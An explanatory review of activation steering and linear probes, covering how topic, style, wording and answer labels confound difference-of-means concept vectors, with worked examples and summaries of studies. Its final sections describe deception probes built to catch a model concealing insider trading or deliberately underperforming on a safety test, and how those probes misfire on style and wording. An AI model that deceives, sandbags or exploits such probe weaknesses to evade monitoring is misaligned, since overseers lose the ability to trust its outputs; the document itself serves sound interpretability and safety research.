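# Concept confounds in activation steering: how topic and style get into concept vectors, and how to keep them out

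## How a concept vector is built and used to steer a model

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining the model or rewording the prompt. While the model generates text, the user adds a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to its internal state. The vector represents a concept, such as politeness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or weddings, and adding it makes the concept more prominent in the output. Researchers usually compute the vector by comparing texts that show the concept with texts that lack it. Any other consistent difference between the two groups, in subject matter, style or layout, also goes into the vector, so the user unintentionally steers toward that difference too.

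*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's internal states on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's internal state as it processes other text. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced contrastive activation addition, which averages that difference over hundreds of prompt pairs.

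### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers, with 1,600 entries in the older GPT-2-XL and several thousand in larger models. The model's layers change this list one after another, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

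Each layer has two parts. An attention part brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part works on each token separately. Both parts read the current activation h and add their result to it:

h_mid = h + attention(norm(h))

h_next = h_mid + feedforward(norm(h_mid))

Here "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard size. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum once more and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores give the probabilities for the next token. Because layers only add to the sum, a vector added to the residual stream at layer 12 stays there to the end, and every later layer receives it as part of its input.

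Steering also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a model encodes a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. Where this is true, moving an activation forward or backward along that direction should strengthen or weaken the concept.

### The difference of means

The recipe starts from a contrast set: positive texts, in which the concept is present, and negative texts, in which it is absent. The user runs the model on each text and records activations at one chosen layer. A text has many tokens, so the user keeps either the activation at the last token or the average over tokens, which leaves one vector per text. Averaging these over the positive texts gives μ₊, averaging over the negative texts gives μ₋, and the concept vector is the difference of means:

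v = μ₊ − μ₋

During generation the user multiplies v by a number α and adds it to the activation at the same layer:

h' = h + αv

The remaining layers process h' just as they would have processed h. For example, suppose each activation had only two numbers. If the positive texts average (4, 1) and the negative texts average (1, 3), then v = (3, −2), and steering with α = 2 turns an activation of (0, 5) into (6, 1).

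Contrast sets can be small. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts, used 144 training texts per concept. Panickssery and colleagues used two copies of each multiple-choice question, one ending with the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and one ending with the other letter. Computing a vector took them less than five minutes on one graphics processor. More recent work often has a model write the texts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gave models the same prompt twice, once with an instruction to show a behaviour and once with an instruction to show its opposite, and built vectors from 128 such pairs of responses.

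The calculation identifies the concept only through the labels "positive" and "negative", which sort the texts into two groups, and v is the average difference between those groups.

### Strength, layer and position

The strength α sets how far the vector shifts the model's activations, and in which direction. At α = 0 the model runs as usual. A positive value moves the output toward the concept, and a negative value moves it away. Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 whether people should eat only dessert at every meal. With a sycophancy vector at strength 2, the model generated an answer calling this a great idea, and at −2 it generated a refusal to recommend the diet.

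Raising α strengthens steering only up to a point. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied eleven models and found that the probability of most concept-related words rises with α, peaks and then falls, while a few words keep rising until they crowd out the rest. In the limit, the output no longer depends on the prompt, because once αv is much larger than everything else in the sum, the final rescaling preserves only the direction of v. At α = 200, the most probable next words included "cardiovascular" and "neurological" for a medical vector, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for a mathematics one. Moderate strengths also made every model they tested worse at predicting ordinary web text, and the decline was slow at first and then faster as α moved away from 0 in either direction.

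Very strong steering can also make an evaluation misleading. Hundia and colleagues noticed that an automatic judge may score nonsense as hallucination, which would make a hallucination vector look successful. They therefore kept a steering setting only if more than 28 of its 32 responses were fluent.

Values of α do not carry over between models. The best results in *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) came at 50 or 75 for Gemma 2 models and at 2 or 3 for Llama 3.1 models. Some researchers standardise the scale. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes scaling the vector to length 1 before use. *VERS* (2026) also multiplies the unit vector by the length of the current activation, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the activation.

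The layer matters because no steering method can work where the residual stream does not yet represent the concept (Billa, 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*). In Llama 2 7B Chat, Panickssery and colleagues saw the activations for refusing and complying answers separate abruptly between layers 9 and 10, and steering had its largest effect around layer 13. Steering too late leaves few layers to act on the change. Since the best layer varies with the model and the behaviour, most users search for it. Hundia and colleagues tried 22 layers at five strengths each, 110 runs per behaviour and model, then showed that a method requiring less compute does nearly as well. They ranked layers by how cleanly the positive and negative activations separate along v. On multiple-choice questions, the best of the three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 97% of the improvement that the full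 search had found. However, a layer can also rank high because the positive and negative texts differ in something other than the concept, such as topic.

The user chooses a token position twice, first when recording activations. Hundia and colleagues compared the average over all response tokens, the last response token, and the last prompt token. The last response token did worst overall. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a vector from that token reached a judge's score of 0.39 out of 1 at the best layer, against 0.98 for the average and 0.97 for the last prompt token. But for survival instinct, the last prompt token beat the average in all three models.

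The second choice is which tokens to add the vector to. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) distinguishes steering every token, including the prompt, from steering only the generated tokens. Panickssery and colleagues did the latter, which leaves the activations of the user's question unchanged.

### Reading a concept with the same vector

A concept vector can also serve as a probe, which measures the concept in a text without steering the model. The user takes the dot product of the text's activation with v, multiplying the matching entries and adding the products. With v = (3, −2), an activation of (4, 1) scores 12 − 2 = 10 and an activation of (1, 3) scores 3 − 6 = −3. A high score places the text toward the positive side of the concept.

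The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive text scores above a random negative one. Suppose two positive texts score 10 and 4, and two negative texts score 6 and −3. The positive text scores higher in three of the four possible pairings (all but 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.0.

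A vector that detects a concept well may still steer poorly. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, difference-of-means vectors had the highest average AUROC of all the methods, 0.942. When used for steering, they averaged 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting the model for the concept averaged 0.894. The high AUROC is also somewhat suspect, because a classifier that only counted words, with no access to the model's activations, reached 0.914 on the same texts. Most of that detection was therefore possible from vocabulary alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction can predict a concept well by relying on variation that is merely correlated with it, and need not be the best direction for steering.

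Researchers compare two vectors using cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so their cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

In spaces with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions usually have a cosine similarity close to 0. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) compared slang-related directions in Gemma-2-9B with 1,000 random ones and found an average magnitude of 0.015 at layer 9. Some style vectors are much more similar to each other. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) tested a small Llama model and reported an average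 of 0.53 between difference-of-means vectors for "empathetic" and "formal". This could be because the two styles have something in common inside the model or because the two contrast sets share some other feature, and the similarity alone isn't enough to tell which.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, so they depended on the prompt type as well as the behaviour.

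### Confounds, and a vector for formal tone

A confound is a property other than the concept that differs systematically between the positive and negative texts. Suppose someone wants a vector for formal tone and collects letters from law firms as positive texts and chat messages about football as negative ones. The labels are correct, but the letters are also about contracts and deadlines, run to several paragraphs and open with a salutation, while the messages are about goals and referees and are one line long. Topic, length and genre all differ along with formality, so the difference of means contains all of them.

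The user might now steer with this vector and ask for a note inviting a friend to dinner on Friday. Without steering, the model might write "Dinner at mine on Friday?" With a little steering, it might write "I would be delighted if you could join me for dinner on Friday," and the user concludes that the vector works. At a higher strength, the note begins "Further to our previous correspondence, you are hereby notified" and sets a deadline for the reply. With a negative α, the invitation turns chatty, as it should, but also mentions last night's match. Adjusting α does not help, because it scales everything in v equally.

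The probe made from this vector could look excellent, because it would probably separate new legal letters from new football chat almost perfectly. But it might score a slangy message between two lawyers about a contract as formal, and a stiff letter from a football association as less formal than it is.

Whether a difference is a confound depends on what the user says the vector is for. The same v would be acceptable as a vector for "legal correspondence". Vocabulary is harder to classify because word choice is part of what makes a text formal, but a word like "hereby" is also characteristic of legal writing. To study slang apart from vocabulary, Kialy and colleagues collected sentences that use the same words in literal and slang senses, such as "sick" for a person who feels ill and for a car that looks good.

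According to *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026), positive and negative prompts often differ in length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing, and the vector may encode these artifacts instead of the concept.

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) ran into a problem similar to the one in the imagined dinner invitation. They wanted LLaDA, a model that refines all the words of a text in parallel, to write more formal reviews. They used a variant of the method above, in which a second network (a sparse autoencoder) first splits activations into many separate features and the user then shifts the features that differ between formal and informal text. Their formality data came from news-related text, including government proceedings, and steering toward formality made the model repeat "president of the Senate" in loops. Zhou and colleagues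 concluded that the features had picked up legislative vocabulary along with the formal register. They then drew both sides of the contrast from film reviews, using a classifier to label them as formal or informal. Only 263 of 20,000 reviews were clearly informal, which limited the new contrast set to 263 texts per side.

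## How a topic or style gets into a difference of means

The imagined formality vector included legal content because the formal texts were all legal letters and the informal ones were not. How much of a topic or style enters a vector depends on how often it occurs on each side of the contrast and how far it moves the model's activations. A simple additive model gives the exact relation.

### An activation as a sum of parts

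Suppose that the activation of a text is

h = b + c·C + t·T + s·S + e

The vector b is the same for all texts. The concept step C is the shift in the activation when the concept is present, and T and S are the steps for a topic and a style. The numbers c, t and s are each 1 if the text has the corresponding property and 0 if it does not. The noise e is everything else that varies from text to text.

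*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) assumes a general form of this sum, in which each activation combines a few features from a long list. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses a two-part version, with one component common to all words and one specific to each word. It subtracts a baseline to remove the common component.

Now take the average over the positive texts. The common part b stays as it is, while t averages to t₊, the share of positive texts that are on the topic. The same goes for c and s, and for the negative texts. Subtracting one average from the other gives

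v = (c₊ − c₋)·C + (t₊ − t₋)·T + (s₊ − s₋)·S + (e₊ − e₋)

The common part cancels, leaving v with each property's step multiplied by the difference between its two shares. If all the labels are correct, c₊ is 1 and c₋ is 0, so v contains the full concept step. If one text in ten on each side is mislabeled, c₊ is 0.9 and c₋ is 0.1, so v contains only 0.8 of that step. For a property that varies by degree, such as sentence length, the difference between the two averages replaces the difference in shares.

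When the labels are correct, the share of texts containing the concept differs as much as possible between the two sets, but the share with a given topic or style can still differ by any amount. A topic that shifts the activations a lot can contribute more to the difference of means than the concept does, even if its share differs less between the sets.

An existing dataset may already contain unequal shares of each category. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) describes emotion vectors from a dataset in which some emotions are much more common than others. The researchers did not reweight the categories, and they caution that the vectors may partly reflect the dataset's make-up.

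### A topic in 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives

Let u and w be two directions of length 1, at right angles to each other. The concept step is 2u and the topic step is 3w. The topic occurs in 90% of the positive texts and 20% of the negative ones. Leaving noise aside,

v = (1 − 0)·2u + (0.9 − 0.2)·3w = 2u + 2.1w

The length of v is √(4 + 4.41) = 2.9. Its cosine similarity is 2/2.9 = 0.69 with the concept and 2.1/2.9 = 0.72 with the topic, so the vector meant to represent the concept points slightly more toward the topic. Adding v at α = 1 moves any text a full concept step and 70% of a topic step.

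If the topic instead occurs in 55% of both sets, its share difference is zero, so it cancels and v = 2u, even though more than half of the texts are about the topic. Near-balance also works fairly well here. Shares of 55% and 45% leave 0.3w in the vector, which then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the concept and 0.15 with the topic.

Balancing does not help with steps that overlap inside the model. If u and w had a cosine similarity of 0.3, the balanced vector 2u would have the same similarity with the topic direction w, and steering with it would promote the topic a little. *Superposition Without Interference?* similarly proves that changing one feature distorts the model's output only slightly when the features are almost at right angles.

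In practice, a concept vector can pick up one dominant topic or a mixture of many. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately skewed its data about 90% toward one topic, and the resulting mean-based vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) used a language model to list the concepts that one difference-of-means vector brought out, and they covered many unrelated topics.

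### Sampling noise

The last term of the formula, e₊ − e₋, would vanish with unlimited data. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative texts, it has a squared length of about

σ²d(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where d is the number of entries in an activation and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Averaging n texts reduces the variance of an entry from σ² to σ²/n, the variances of the two averages add up, and there are d entries. (This assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in every entry.) *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (2025) gives the matching rate for the error of a single average, which grows with the square root of the dimension divided by the sample size.

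The sampling error in each entry can be small while the error across the whole vector is large. With σ = 0.1, d = 4,096 and 50 texts per side, the error's squared length is 0.01 × 4,096 × 0.04 = 1.64, so its length is 1.28, more than half the concept step. This lowers the balanced vector's cosine similarity with the concept from 1 to 0.84. With 500 texts per side, the similarity is 0.98.

The topic shares also vary by chance. If the topic has a true share of 50% in both sources and the user draws 50 texts from each, the difference between the sample shares has a standard deviation of 0.1. Chance alone typically leaves about 0.3w in the vector.

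More data from the same sources removes these accidents but not a systematic skew. In the 90/20 example, the cosine similarity with the concept approaches only 0.69 as the user collects more texts. The skewed vector is also more reproducible than a balanced one, because the topic adds a large component that is the same in both samples. With separate samples of 50 texts a side, two skewed vectors would have a cosine similarity of about 0.84 with each other, compared with about 0.71 for two balanced ones.

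*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis (Braun, 2025), examined how quickly steering vectors converge on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. For most datasets, cosine similarity was above 0.9 at 100 samples and above 0.95 at 150. A few hundred texts are probably enough for a stable vector in such settings, but a stable vector can still be confounded.

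### Principal components and trained classifiers

The difference of means is one of several ways to get a vector from a contrast set. Some researchers use the first principal component, the direction along which a collection of vectors varies most. Others train a classifier to separate positive from negative activations and use its weights as the steering vector.

The first principal component of all the activations is computed without the labels. In the 90/20 example, with equally many texts on each side, it has a cosine similarity of 0.50 with the concept and 0.87 with the topic. Balancing the topic moves the component even further from the concept. With the topic in 55% of both sets, the activations have a variance of 9 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.23 along the topic and 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1 along the concept, so the first component is the topic direction and contains none of the concept.

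Computing the component from the differences between paired texts has a related weakness. If every positive activation equals its negative partner plus 2u, the differences do not vary along u, and the first component picks up whatever else differs from pair to pair. (This holds for standard principal component analysis, which subtracts the average first.)

The Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹v, is a convenient stand-in for the classifier because it has an exact formula. Σ is the covariance within the positive texts and within the negative texts, averaged over the two sets. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot among texts with the same label. In the 90/20 example, the variance within the sets is about 1.135 along the topic and 0.01 along the concept. The weights are 2.1/1.135 = 1.85 for the topic and 2/0.01 = 200 for the concept, so the resulting direction contains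 almost no topic.

| Method | Similarity with concept and topic, shares 90% and 20% | Similarity with concept and topic, shares 55% and 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.69 and 0.72 | 1.00 and 0.00 |
| First principal component of all activations | 0.50 and 0.87 | 0.00 and 1.00 |
| Fisher discriminant | 1.00 and 0.01 | 1.00 and 0.00 |

The discriminant does this well only because the example is easy. If the strength of the concept varied between texts with a standard deviation of 1, the topic would be nearly as useful for classification as the concept, and the discriminant's cosine similarities would be 0.73 with the concept and 0.68 with the topic. If the topic occurred in every positive text and no negative one, the topic and concept labels would be identical, and no calculation on those texts could separate the topic from the concept.

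*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model's mistakes are concentrated in one answer class, a vector built from its successes and failures captures a preference for an answer label. Using the first principal component instead led to the same confound, and accuracy on one class of questions fell to 44.2%.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, tested the difference of means, both kinds of principal component and a classifier on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model. The difference of means did best on multiple-choice questions for all seven. For refusal, 90% of the steered model's answers matched the target behaviour with the difference of means, compared with 80% with the classifier and 64% and 66% with the principal components. In their plot of the activations for corrigibility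 (accepting correction by humans), the positive and negative activations differed along a direction nearly perpendicular to the principal component of the differences.

The classifier may have scored lower partly because its vector was too short. Im and Li noticed that this vector pointed in a similar direction to the difference of means but was much shorter, and they tried multipliers only up to 3. On open-ended questions, it had a larger effect than the difference of means for three of the seven behaviours.

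Im and Li also proved that, of all fixed vectors, the difference of means brings the negative activations closest to their positive partners, as measured by the average squared distance. Optimality by this measure does not prevent a confound, because the positive partners' activations also reflect their topics and styles. In the 90/20 example, the best fixed vector by this measure is 2u + 2.1w.

### Why the best reading direction may steer badly

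Directions from classifiers often steer worse than the difference of means, even though the classifier in the additive example discards most of the topic. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains how a classifier's direction can steer worse even without a confound.

Suppose the topic is balanced but its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the concept. A text on the topic then gets a higher concept score just because the two directions overlap. Training a classifier tilts its direction away from the topic until the topic hardly affects the score. With the step lengths and noise used above and half of the texts on the topic, the tilt lowers the classifier direction's cosine similarity with the concept to 0.95. Real activations contain many overlapping features, and the tilts can add up.

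The tilt helps with reading, which needs a score that ignores everything except the concept. Steering should move an activation the way the concept moves it, and the tilt only turns the vector away from that direction. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) relates this gap to omitted-variable bias, the error in a regression that leaves out a variable correlated with one it includes.

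Marks and Tegmark built truth directions from statements about cities and used them to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish words as true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident as for a true statement). The difference-of-means direction scored 0.77, and the direction from logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, scored 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70B model, the two scores were close, at 0.58 and 0.55.

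The same experiment also showed that a vector computed without truth labels can get a high steering score. In the 13B model, a difference of means between likely and unlikely endings of nonfactual text scored 0.70. It may have worked because, among the Spanish statements, the probability of a statement's text had a correlation of 0.95 with whether the statement was true.

These comparisons test two or three separate directions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker tested a continuous range between the discriminant and the difference of means:

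r = (Σ + λI)⁻¹v

Here, I is the identity matrix, and Sadeghi and Becker scaled r to length 1. A small λ adjusts strongly for variation within the sets, as a classifier does. As λ grows, the adjustment weakens and r approaches the difference of means. They used 13 values of λ, plus the difference of means, in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They studied truthfulness with answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and sentiment with 2,000 Yelp reviews.

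They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, so that no direction could score higher just by disturbing the model more. They measured the side effect as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences. They measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one or, for sentiment, for positive words over negative ones.

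Reading worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per dimension within the sets. The AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 at that value and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times as large. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best reading direction was. When Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

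How much the choice of direction matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, a direction near the best probe had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two had 27–56% more effect. But the probe was given up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had only the first 24 words and a closing phrase. When both used the same sentiment texts, the probe-like direction had only 22–54% of the effect of the difference of means, and the advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best direction for reading still differed from the best direction for steering in all six combinations.

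This is good evidence against reusing a probe for steering without testing it first, at least for these two concepts. It doesn't show that the difference of means contains only the concept. Sadeghi and Becker planted no confound, and they measured the side effect on neutral sentences, so they could have missed a shift in topic on the actual task. In Gemma, the difference of means also contained a large component that helped with neither reading nor steering.

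Sampling noise also affects trained probes more than averages. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derived the weight that a linear regression gives to each principal component of the activations:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

The user again chooses the penalty λ, which ordinary regression sets to zero. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the target by chance. Without the penalty, regression divides that covariance by the component's variance, so the components that vary least can get the largest weights.

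Emneby and colleagues used 8,000 prompts to fit probes for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They then copied the activation's component along the probe direction from one person to another and checked whether the predicted decade changed accordingly. The squared error was 13.7 with the unpenalised probe, the same as with no intervention, and 7.1 with a penalised probe. As the penalty grows, the probe's weights become proportional to the covariances between the activations and the label. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the direction of the difference of means.

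In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) found a similar pattern with 50 concepts in four models. Small movements along difference-of-means directions had 26% more potential to change the output than equally small movements along probe directions. When they confined the probes to the directions the output was most sensitive to, steering improved by a median of 17–118%, depending on the model, and median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

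### Where the additive model fails

The additive model assumes that the concept shifts every activation by the same step. Suppose instead that formality shifts legal texts by one step, C₁, and sports texts by another, C₂. If a share p of the texts on each side is legal, the topics themselves cancel and

v = p·C₁ + (1 − p)·C₂

If the two topics have equal shares and their steps are equally long and at right angles, v has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each step. If the steps point in opposite directions instead, v is zero. Balancing the topics removes the topic term from v, but it doesn't create a common concept step if the model has none. If the topics are unbalanced, their shares in the positive texts set the weight of each step. For example, if 90% of the positive texts are legal, v contains 0.9 times the legal formality step and 0.1 times the sporting one, in addition to the topic term.

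Marks and Tegmark found directions that differed in this way. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y". In the 70B model, the two sets of statements shared a direction. For statements about cities and their negations, the 13B model's directions were roughly at right angles at one layer and aligned at later ones.

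A second confound can make the concept step appear to change. Marks and Tegmark suggested that a feature for close association, such as that between Beijing and China, correlates with truth in the plain statements about cities and with falsehood in the negated ones. The truth step might then be the same in both sets, with the association feature added to one vector and subtracted from the other.

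The later layers may also respond differently to the same vector in different contexts. Shafran and Geva calculated, for single contexts, the direction that most raises the probability of words related to a concept. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context and applied in another kept at most about 40% of its alignment with the concept. They tested small changes in activations rather than how the model stores the concept, so their result does not refute the additive model. But it means that even a perfectly isolated concept vector could steer well in one context and poorly in another.

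The steering effect can also depend on a feature that is balanced across the contrast set. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomised whether the target answer was option A or option B, so the letter should have cancelled from the vector. The average steering effect still differed greatly depending on which letter was the target. Im and Li found that the effect also depends on which answer the model favours before steering. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the difference of means lowered that answer's probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points.

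Under the additive model, if the concept step is constant and the paired texts differ in little else, the difference vectors from all the pairs should point in nearly the same direction, which users can check. Braun found that steering was more reliable for datasets where they did, and attributed much of the unreliability to behaviours that no single direction describes well. But agreement between pairs does not rule out a confound, since a style difference shared by every pair would also increase that agreement.

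## Confounds found in real datasets: labels, wording, style, format and authorship

In the worked examples, the topic shares were known in advance, so the size of the confound could be calculated. With a real contrast set, researchers usually find a confound by testing the vector on texts in which the concept and the suspected confound no longer occur together. Most documented cases involve probes, but those involving answer labels come from steering.

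### Answer labels

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos examined an apparent fix for a reasoning failure in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They gave the model pairs of statements and asked whether the second follows from the first (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice". The model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it solved nearly all of the 11,427 entailment problems and none of the 4,957 contradiction problems.

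To isolate correct reasoning, Yuan and Vlachos averaged the activations at layer 13 of 16 over the problems the model had solved and subtracted the average over the problems it had failed. But nearly every solved problem was an entailment problem and nearly every failed one was a contradiction problem, so the vector also contained the difference between the two labels. They call this the label-outcome confound. It is close to the additive model's worst case, where the concept and the confound occur in exactly the same texts.

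The vector nevertheless looked like a complete success. Adding it only on contradiction problems raised accuracy on them from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on the entailment problems did not change, because the model solved those without the vector.

Their cross-rule transfer test removes that protection. The user adds the vector on all problem types that the unsteered model already solves at least 95% of the time, then checks the accuracy and the labels of any new errors. If accuracy stays at 95% or above, Yuan and Vlachos classify the vector as a repair of the model's reasoning. If accuracy collapses and most of the errors carry the label that the vector was supposed to help with, they classify it as an override of the answer. On 500 entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, with 298 false answers of "contradiction". A vector built from the model's failures on MNLI, a set of more natural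 sentences, reduced accuracy to 35.4% on problems the model could already solve.

The problems in this test must have the same answer labels as the original task. Checking for side effects on trivia would have missed the override, because no trivia question has the answer "contradiction".

Another control tested where in the response the vector had its effect. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a label. Adding the vector only at the label token kept the success rate on contradiction problems at 100%, while adding it only during the reasoning had no effect. This is the most direct evidence that the vector changed the answer without improving the reasoning. Yuan and Vlachos also added a constant to the model's score for the target label, with no steering vector, and got the same accuracy as steering on three other reasoning tests. That match is weaker evidence, since any two methods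 that force the same label will have the same accuracy.

Two details of the study are unclear. Its formula subtracts failures from successes, which should give a vector pointing toward entailment, yet adding the vector produced contradictions. Also, according to the text, no steering strength restored the contradiction answers without ruining the entailment ones, but a table lists perfect accuracy for strengths from 0.25 to 1. The selected strength was 1.5, so the 40.4% may greatly overstate the damage from weaker steering. A weak label bias could even pass the cross-rule transfer test by changing only the answers on which the model is nearly undecided.

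Balancing the labels would have kept this confound out of the vector, but the label can still affect how well steering works, as in the earlier example of options A and B. That example comes from *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), who also balanced "Yes" and "No" where those were the answers. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets and measured, for each question, how fast the model's preference for the target option changed as the steering strength went from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, the preference fell for almost half of the questions, the opposite of the intended effect.

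The letter or word that stood for the target behaviour often explained a large part of this variation. A dataset on corrigibility was easier to steer when the target was option B, and one on self-awareness when it was option A. Most datasets were easier to steer toward "Yes" than "No", though there were many exceptions. Tan and colleagues point out that correcting the model's initial preference for a letter would not help, because the letter affects how much steering changes that preference. An average over balanced questions can therefore hide the fact that a vector works mainly for one letter.

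### Wording about deception

Deception probes are supposed to detect when a model is trying to mislead someone. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained them on two simple datasets, one with instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on more realistic situations in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct behaved deceptively, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The AUROC for separating honest from deceptive responses was between 0.96 and 0.999. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, their probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

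The comparison with ordinary chat also revealed a confound. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a summary of its own study, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research reports that the probe gave much lower scores to chat unrelated to deception, and suggests that the probe may partly detect "deception-related" text. The probe also gave high scores to some honest confessions of earlier deception.

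Ordinary chat rarely mentions deception, so a threshold that flags 1% of it could flag far more than 1% of honest responses in conversations about lying. The role-playing probe separated deceptive responses from honest ones in the same kind of scenario, but not from the unrelated chat. A third version read the activations after a follow-up question asking whether the last response had been deceptive, with the answer "No". It separated deceptive responses from unrelated chat almost perfectly.

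Such wording could enter through the instructions in the contrast set. Each instruction tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person", and the same factual statement follows in both cases. Attention carries information from the instruction into the activations for the statement, so the probe can learn a trace of the words "honest" and "deceptive" along with any intention to deceive.

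Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the same probes on text that was false or sounded deceptive but was not intended to deceive. In one set, the model completed statements sarcastically or played a game that allowed only wrong answers. In another, it played an alien or a medieval peasant and stated that character's false beliefs. In a third, it recited, paraphrased or translated a deceptive line from the prompt. The probes often flagged many of these honest responses as deceptive.

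These tests separate intention from several other properties at once. A sarcastic answer is both false and unusual in tone, and a translated lie repeats someone else's words. So a false alarm shows that the probe responds to something besides deception, but we can't tell what from the type of text alone.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of the instructions mattered more than any other choice it compared in building a probe. The paper compares 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, factual statements, layers and token selections. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the set of statements and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

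With the default pair, the probe had an AUROC of 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. This is below 0.5, so honest responses tended to score higher than lies. An instruction pair written specifically about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697, but this is optimistic because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best pair for each dataset after seeing the test results. Averaged over ten datasets, the AUROC was 0.689 with the default pair, 0.721 with the best single pair and 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset.

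They conclude that the instructions capture different kinds of deceptive intent, and the pairs that worked best did tend to match the situation. However, changing the instruction from "be deceptive" to "give in to pressure" changes both the kind of deception and the words. A probe trained on instructions about pressure may do better on texts about pressure partly because it responds to the topic. Honest texts about the same pressure would be needed to separate the two explanations.

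### Style

A probe can also fail because the training texts were all written in one style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this with Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on text in the original neutral style, but their performance fell sharply on other styles. Training on several styles restored the AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles absent from the training data.

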